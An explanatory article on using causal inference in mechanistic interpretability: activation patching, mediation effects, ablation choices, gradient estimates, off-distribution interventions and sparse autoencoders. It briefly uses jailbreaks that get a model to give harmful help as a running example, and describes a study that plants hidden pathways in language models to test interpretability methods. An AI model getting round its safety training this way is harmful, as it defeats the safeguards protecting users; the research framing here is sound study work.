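# Using causal inference to break neural networks into components and explain their behaviour

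## Background: a neural network as a causal system

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on data rather than writing rules for it, so the network performs a task without anyone having specified how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a network does this by studying its internals. Its main tool is experiment. Researchers change something inside a trained network, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and compare the new output with the original. Causal inference is the theory of how to draw conclusions about causes from data and experiments, developed largely for fields such as medicine and economics. It helps researchers state exactly what an experiment on a network's internals has shown.

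### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position by a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and brings in a mixture of their contents based on those weights. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

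Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out in full: at any depth, the stream equals the initial encoding of the input plus the output of every attention module and MLP so far. An experimenter can therefore subtract or swap one contribution at the point where it enters the sum. Later modules take the altered sum as their input, though, so their contributions may change too.

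A network's activations are the numbers it computes at internal points while processing an input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed. A component is any part that an analyst treats as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of activations or a piece of the weights.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in that sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts. We still lack a description that people can follow. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model as a single enormous composite function, but the formula would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular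 context.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to identify what we don't yet understand about neural networks. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical or mathematical implementation. We know a neural network's implementation almost perfectly, but researchers still have to discover its goal and algorithm.

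Nearly every part of a neural network has some effect on the output, so identifying the parts that do tells us little. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link from each neuron to everything downstream of it, which merely reproduces the network's wiring. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon, almost every weight enters into the calculation, just as it does when the chatbot writes a cake recipe. A useful analysis has to ask a narrower question, such as which components make the difference between refusing and complying, by how much, and on which prompts.

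### Structural causal models and interventions

Researchers make "the difference" precise using the structural causal model, a formalism associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It contains exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the system, and endogenous variables, whose values the system computes. Each endogenous variable has a structural equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a graph, which in the standard case has no loops.

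A network fits this definition almost without adjustment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small example:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X is exogenous, and the hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y are endogenous. The layer functions are the structural equations, and the computation graph is the causal graph. The network is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the choice of input. For this reason *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts. The distribution represents the behaviour under study. The same component can have a different average effect on different prompts.

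An intervention replaces one or more structural equations and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant, for instance by setting a neuron to zero. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function. Pearl's do-notation distinguishes setting a value from observing it. p(Y | H₂ = h) is the distribution of outputs on runs where H₂ happened to equal h, while p(Y | do(H₂ = h)) is the distribution of outputs when an experimenter forces H₂ to equal h on every run.

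These two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy X, and the output Y copies only B. In ordinary runs, A predicts Y perfectly, but only because both get their value from X. Forcing A to 1 does not change Y, because no path leads from A to Y.

The example also shows why an analyst should name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. How well A predicts Y and how much setting A changes Y are different estimands. In this example, A predicts Y perfectly, but setting A does not change Y at all. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of equivalents. Recordings of ordinary runs do not identify the effect of A, because a network in which Y copied A would produce the same recordings, although a single intervention would distinguish the two networks.

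In medicine or economics, much of the difficulty lies in estimating the effect of an intervention that nobody can carry out. Researchers can usually carry out the intervention on a neural network, but then have difficulty using its effect to explain the network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a component's effect is identifiable once the model and the intervention are fully specified, but that the effect does not identify the component as the unique location of a mechanism, because another pathway might be enough to produce the same behaviour.

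### Pearl's three levels, and the case of refusal

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level generally does not settle a question at a higher level. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this hierarchy to interpretability, with refusal as the running example.

**Association.** Researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refuses or complies, and test whether the activations h at some layer predict the outcome y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not establish that the layer computes refusal or even that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would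 conclude that the pond represents the word.

**Intervention.** The researchers replace the activations at the layer with another value h̃ and compare the resulting rate of refusal, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. If the rates differ, they may conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. They have not shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the model's safety training).

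A **counterfactual** question is about one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak got the model to give harmful help on prompt x₀, with activations h₀, we can ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending it to other inputs requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

Joshi and colleagues use the same hierarchy to compare what common methods aim to show with what their evidence supports. The table summarises their classification. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction or subspace proposed to represent one concept. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and ablation removes a component's contribution.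 A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

| Method | Claim often attached to it | What the evidence supports | Level of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents and uses the concept | The concept is decodable from these activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's own unique set of concepts | One sparse description reconstructs the activations well | Association |
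| Automated description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
| Activation patching or ablation | This component is the mechanism | Changing this component changes the output on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
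| Steering (adding a direction to the activations) | The model has an internal variable for the concept | Adding the direction shifts the outputs | Intervention |

The same authors also examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which some researchers use loosely by convention. The figure is therefore better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

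### What full access makes easy, and what stays hard

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network with perfect precision, so they can test claims about its structure unusually strictly. Anyone with the same model can also repeat a run exactly. Economists usually cannot run the experiments they need. Neuroscientists can stimulate brain regions, switch genetically modified neurons on and off with light, and breed animals that lack a particular gene, but their instruments are imprecise and no brain is ever in exactly the same state twice.

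Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the background factors behind what actually happened, make the intervention, and compute the outcome with those background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activations had taken the values they have for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two, so its results are evidence about interventions rather than counterfactuals.

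That verdict seems too strict for raw activations. The background factor is the prompt, which the researcher already has, and the structural equations are the network itself. As Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention fully determine all the resulting activations and the output. (If the model samples its words at random, the random draws have to be recorded too.) So the researcher can answer the question about layer 5 with one extra run, but still has to say what stays fixed. Overwriting one activation leaves others at their values from the original prompt, and the combination may be one that no real input would produce. *The Tangled Web They Weave* answers a different counterfactual question by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network, so that all the activations shift together.

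The objection is much stronger when the question is about a concept. Suppose someone asks whether a model would have given the same answer without its internal representation of honesty. No variable in the computation graph is labelled "honesty", so they first need a justified link between the concept and some pattern of activation before they can compute the answer.

Successful steering does not establish that link. If adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations reliably makes a model's answers more honest, then v can be used to control their honesty. But according to Joshi and colleagues, v may mix several concepts, be only one of many directions that would have the same effect, or work through a shortcut outside the model's usual computation. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be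 the only, or the complete, representation of refusal.

What would justify the link? Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern correlates with the property well enough for a probe to detect it.
- Use: removing the information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
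- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern into a run on an input that lacks the property makes the model more likely to treat that input as if it had it.

The last two criteria call for interventions, so a probe alone cannot meet them. Meeting all three criteria may still leave the concept ambiguous if the test data are too uniform. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. Whatever the method, an analyst cannot tell from those texts whether it has found sentiment, topic or a blend. The analyst needs data in which one varies without the other, or further assumptions that are stated openly. Causal abstraction, a formal way of testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, makes the link between the network's internals and the concept part of the hypothesis under test.

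### The causal-mechanistic approach

Most of these experiments rest on two working assumptions: that a trained network can be split into components with distinct causal roles, and that these components and their connections are enough to reconstruct and explain the system's behaviour. *Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of essays that disputes this view, calls it the causal–mechanistic paradigm. The first assumption can be true without the second. For example, a researcher might know that ablating a certain head reduces refusals and still be unable to predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar request.

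Researchers can also choose how much the reconstruction must reproduce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a causal-mechanistic explanation as a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. By that standard, an explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's activations layer by layer, as well as matching its outputs, because two different algorithms can give the same outputs. Many experimental tests compare only outputs.

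Researchers were trying to explain neural networks through their components before they had causal methods for doing so. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of the field with the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues that popularised backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks. Those networks were small enough for Rumelhart and colleagues to inspect every weight and activation and work out the rules the networks followed. This became impossible as networks grew, and during the 2010s researchers relied mostly on visualisations and probes, which yield correlations. Around 2017 and 2018, some began to force individual neurons on or off. In 2020, Vig and colleagues introduced causal mediation analysis to language models. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, internal variables through which an input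 affects the output, and scored each one's causal importance.

Also in 2020, Olah and colleagues set out a research programme on circuits, based on work with image-recognition networks. They described a network as a set of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers soon applied the idea to language models, and by 2023 they had described induction heads, a pair of attention heads that together enable learning from examples in the prompt, and a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "Mary gave a book to". Mediation analysis could already measure the effects of individual parts, and the circuits programme added the goal of explaining how the parts work together. Mueller and colleagues combine the two by defining the "algorithm" that interpretability researchers seek as, in effect, a complete causal graph that explains how the model will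 generalise.

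## Measuring what a component does by changing it

To build a causal account of a behaviour, researchers first need to know which components contribute to it and by how much. They usually find out through activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
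2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. This is the base run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The pair of prompts determines which components patching can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

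Researchers also have to choose a metric. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which here is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". A component that makes the model more likely to name any city, raising both scores equally, doesn't change the difference, so the metric picks out components that affect which city the model names. Probabilities are harder to interpret because they depend exponentially on the logits. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy can miss a component whose contribution is too small to change the top answer. The logit difference can also mislead when the model strongly favours the wrong answer, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower that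 answer's score and look like an improvement.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied the procedure to a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran the model on a recording of rain, but replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's classification changed. Patching only the second or only the third MLP was also enough to change the classification. These results do not show how much of the difference between the two sounds normally passes through each MLP.

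### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect between the paths that carry it. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat a neuron or an attention head like the aspirin. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their metric was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In one example, the ratio was about 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man". They define three effects of changing the word:

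- The **total effect** is the change in the metric when the word changes and the whole network responds. Vig and colleagues express it as a proportion, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The **natural direct effect** is the change when the prompt has "man" but the mediator keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The **natural indirect effect** is the change when the prompt still has "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it would have for "man". Activation patching measures this, with "man" as the source run and "nurse" as the base run.

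It is tempting to assume that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A small example shows why they need not. Let the input X be 0 or 1, let the mediator M copy X, and let the output be

Y = 3M + X + 2MX

Write Y(x, m) for the output when the input is x and the mediator has the value m. Moving X from 0 to 1 then gives:

- Total effect: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 6
- Natural direct effect: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1
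- Natural indirect effect: Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 3

The direct and indirect effects add up to 4, leaving 2 unexplained. That 2 comes from the interaction term 2MX, which contributes only when M and X are both 1.

Because of the interaction, the measured effect also depends on the starting point. Setting M to 1 while X is 0 raises the output by 3. Setting M to 0 while X is 1 lowers it by 5, from Y(1, 1) = 6 to Y(1, 0) = 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that researchers who patch in different directions are measuring these two quantities. Pearl, like Vig and colleagues, would call the 3 the natural indirect effect, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use that name for the 5 and call the 3 the pure indirect effect.

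Transformers allow many such interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much changing the input changes the component's output, how much it changes the information that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. In the example above, both changes are 1 and the curvature that links them is 2. If the later computation were linear, the interaction would be zero.

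Components can also interact with each other. For neurons in GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from the metric, which is a ratio of probabilities. The ratio is exponential in the logit difference, so effects that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Many tiny effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to roughly e⁴ − 1, or about 54, without any interaction in the logits. But Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other metrics, so the metric is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For attention heads, which they tested on a different dataset, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

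### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt and its altered partner the corrupted prompt. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, known as denoising, tests which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, known as noising, tests which components are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not mirror images. They consider two components, A and B, that feed a third, C:

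| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Break A alone in a clean run | Which direction finds A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C needs both (A AND B) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour fails | Breaking (noising) |
| C needs only one (A OR B) | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works | Restoring (denoising) |

Restoring and breaking components both identify C. In a transformer, the AND pattern can arise from components in series, such as a later head that depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern from components in parallel, such as redundant heads. Components in series don't always produce the AND pattern, though. In a pure chain where A feeds B and B alone determines the output, restoring either component restores the behaviour, and breaking either one breaks it. Restoring and breaking give different results when the later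 component also needs something else.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's clean activation doesn't recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's activation works, because it already reflects everything before it. Denoising, which restores clean activations, therefore finds only the neuron, while noising, which corrupts them, finds the head, the neuron and both words. A successful restoration may identify only the last step of a process.

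The same thing happens in a real model. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the model's 144 attention heads in both directions, restoring it and breaking it, using corrupted prompts with three different names. One head that copies the right name into the answer had the largest effect when restored (2.575 logits) but only the twelfth largest when broken (0.294 logits). Its contribution shrinks when the rest of the circuit is working, as one would expect if other heads can make up for its loss (self-repair).

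Nine other heads showed the opposite pattern. They help the model detect a repeated name and pass that information on. Breaking heads one at a time placed all nine among the 26 most important, but restoring them placed only one there. Ranking heads by breaking alone or restoring alone would have missed a functional part of the circuit, with a different part missed in each case.

The two directions disagree less when the prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For the IOI prompts with three different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. But similar prompts also reveal less. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have little effect in either direction.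 It therefore makes sense to report both directions on more than one kind of prompt pair.

### What to put in the activation's place

Patching from a partner prompt is one way of removing a component's contribution. Suppose f(x) is the component's activation on the input x. An ablation replaces it with one of the following:

- **Zero ablation:** 0
- **Mean ablation:** the average of f over a set of inputs
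- **Resample ablation:** f(x̃), the activation on a different input x̃

Zero ablation needs no second prompt, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, recommends it only when no suitable pair of prompts is available. Zero has no special meaning for most components. A neuron whose activation is always close to 5 contributes a constant amount, which zero ablation removes. Mean and resample ablation mostly preserve such constants and remove what varies across inputs.

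*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the choice between zeroing and resampling can change which components count as part of a circuit. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known program, which calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys the positions. The connection is therefore required only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that used resampling, but compared their results with the circuit required under zero ablation and concluded that the algorithms made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to score individual connections and compared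 the results with the circuit required under resampling, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested the published IOI circuit. The original researchers had replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100%. Resampling activations gave lower scores than replacing them with their averages. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave a higher score than calculating one percentage from the averages. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that different metrics and corruption methods could lead to different interpretations.

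Two kinds of ablation can give completely different results for the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers labelled A and B, and selected 12 neurons with large effects under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The combined effect of the selected neurons was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, and zeroing them had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons appear to work as a group that helps the model recall capitals.

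Yavuz then replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other questions. The margin barely changed, even when the other question's answer was the opposite letter. The neurons' activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relies on these neurons to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about which answer is right.

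Both results are correct because they measure different things. Zero ablation measured how much the model depends on the neurons being active, and resampling measured how much it depends on the differences in their activity between questions. A claim that neurons store or recall a fact needs evidence of the second kind of dependence, which a comparison with random neurons does not provide. The two methods can agree. In a second study, Yavuz tested the larger Qwen3-1.7B on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and chose a separate group of 12 neurons for each question. Zeroing them lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and resampling lowered it by 1.37 times.

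### Estimating effects with a gradient

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component, which becomes expensive when a model has millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (source activation − base activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient measures how quickly the metric changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. The dot means multiplying each entry's difference by its gradient and adding the results. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the whole calculation needs only one run on each input and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

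The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the base activation and the source activation. This is true in the earlier example, Y = 3M + X + 2MX. When X is 0, the gradient with respect to M is 3, and the estimate is exact. But suppose a later neuron outputs the larger of 0 and M − 1, and patching moves M from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at M = 0 is 0, so the formula gives an effect of 0. If patching instead moves M from 3 to 0, the gradient at M = 3 is 1, and the formula gives a fall of 3 instead of 2.

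*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports such errors in a comparison of attribution patching with exact patching on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In one model, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that "directional perturbations" would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but exact patching gave a negative effect. For the other changes, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Agreement between the methods also differed between models, so checking attribution patching on one model does not validate it for another.

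One improvement is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example where M moves from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 2, which is correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method of this type has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, although gradient-based scores in general vary a lot between inputs. Researchers can also use the gradient to shortlist components and then patch them. Yavuz did this in his second study, ranking neurons by their estimated effects and measuring the top 300 exactly. The shortlist may still leave out neurons whose estimated effect is wrongly close to zero.

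### Activations the network would not produce by itself

An intervention is evidence of how a network normally works only if the altered network still works that way. This is doubtful when the intervention creates a combination of activations that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens, even when every activation value comes from a real run. Suppose all natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius r centred at the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can cause the same problem. If a neuron's activation is always either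 −1 or 1, its mean may be 0, a value it never takes.

Grant and colleagues tested three common techniques, including replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and found that all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Some shifts are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is the same. Other shifts, which they call pernicious, may activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and this pathway may even produce the answer that the researcher expected. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour, but may not be for one who only wants to control the model.

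In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted pathway switches on only when activity along a certain direction exceeds its highest value on any test prompt, so the model's answers to those prompts stay the same. They could then turn the pathways off and see which interventions stopped working.

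On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones failed to pick out the successful interventions that depended on planted pathways. Two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those interventions were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

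They had more success with a test of what happens after the intervention. It limits each later neuron to the range of values it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in most of these cases.

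When Liu and Chen applied the test to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions appeared to rely on out-of-range activity. This suggests that hidden pathways relying on such activity are rare, since the test caught 80–94% of the planted ones. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range, so it provides almost no evidence about how common those are.

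The risk is greater when researchers use optimisation to search for the direction to patch, because the search optimises for the expected answer regardless of which pathway produces it. When one such method, distributed alignment search, succeeded on the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes went through planted pathways that the test could detect. Grant and colleagues propose penalising the search for shifting patched activations away from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that went through planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal. Most of the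 remaining successes on the pronoun task still used the planted pathways.

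## Choosing the units: neurons, features and pieces of the weights

An experimenter needs a list of components before patching or ablating any of them. Most of the experiments described so far used neurons, attention heads and MLPs, because transformers are built from these parts. But what the network learned may not divide up the same way. If it doesn't, an experimenter can carry out every intervention correctly and still get confusing results.

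Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, s and t, in mixed form:

a₁ = s + t,  a₂ = s − t

Let the output be Y = (a₁ + a₂)/2, which equals s. When s and t are both 1, zeroing the first neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. When s is 1 and t is −1, the first neuron is already at 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. The effect of zeroing the neuron therefore depends on t, although t has no influence on the output of the intact network. Adding the same amount to both neurons works better, because it changes s without changing t and moves the output by that amount on every input.

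In this network, the direction (1, 1) is a better unit than either neuron because an experimenter can change it without disturbing the other quantity, and the change has a consistent effect. Both properties concern what would happen under an intervention, so choosing units means proposing a causal hypothesis. Structural causal models make a related assumption, that an experimenter can replace one equation and leave the others alone. The two neurons satisfy this assumption, since an experimenter can set each one separately, but setting either one changes both s and t.

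The architecture gives some reason to prefer certain units. An analyst could rotate the residual stream, so that every entry of the vector means something different, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to compensate. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the network would give the same outputs as before, so the architecture gives no particular reason to treat individual entries of the residual stream as units. MLP neurons are a more natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation that mixed their values before that function would change the result.

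### Superposition and the move away from neurons

Researchers first tried neurons as the units, and in image-recognition networks many neurons responded to recognisable things. Others seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. The most famous example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that in a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. His own project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

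The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only concept 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the layer correctly gets 1 for concept 1 and 0 for the other two. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), and both concepts read as 1/2 instead of 1. The overlap causes errors only when concepts occur together, so a network can tolerate it if most concepts are absent most of the time.

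The first neuron in this example takes the value 1 for concept 1 and −1/2 for each of the other two. It looks polysemantic, and zeroing it disturbs all three concepts. If real networks are like this, an analyst has to recover the hidden directions before running useful experiments.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons researchers moved away from neurons. A network's representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons.

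### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the hidden directions from recordings of a network's activations. Given an activation vector a, it computes a strength zᵢ for each feature in its dictionary and rebuilds the vector as

â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the vector, but most of the strengths are zero on any one input. In the standard version, training minimises

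‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty that encourages sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. The features of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers.

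Good reconstruction is evidence of association only, because the training objective involves no interventions. An SAE's training depends entirely on the activations at one layer. If someone replaced every later layer with random numbers, the SAE would learn the same features, so its features can't depend on what the network does with them. A transcoder's training uses more information, since the transcoder has to match how an MLP's output varies with its input. But it can match the MLP on ordinary text while computing the output by different steps. Researchers can get interventional evidence by ablating features or steering with them afterwards, but the units they test were still chosen by an associational criterion.

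The sparsity penalty can also favour features that the network does not use. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "curly" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and processes them separately. A text about a poodle activates both at strength 1. If two features describe this activation, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "poodle" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the activation just as well at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours including "poodle" when the dictionary has spare features. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

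Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes. They found that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, because larger ones contained features they lacked. They then trained another SAE on a larger SAE's feature directions and found that many of these features were not basic parts, because they split into combinations of others. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

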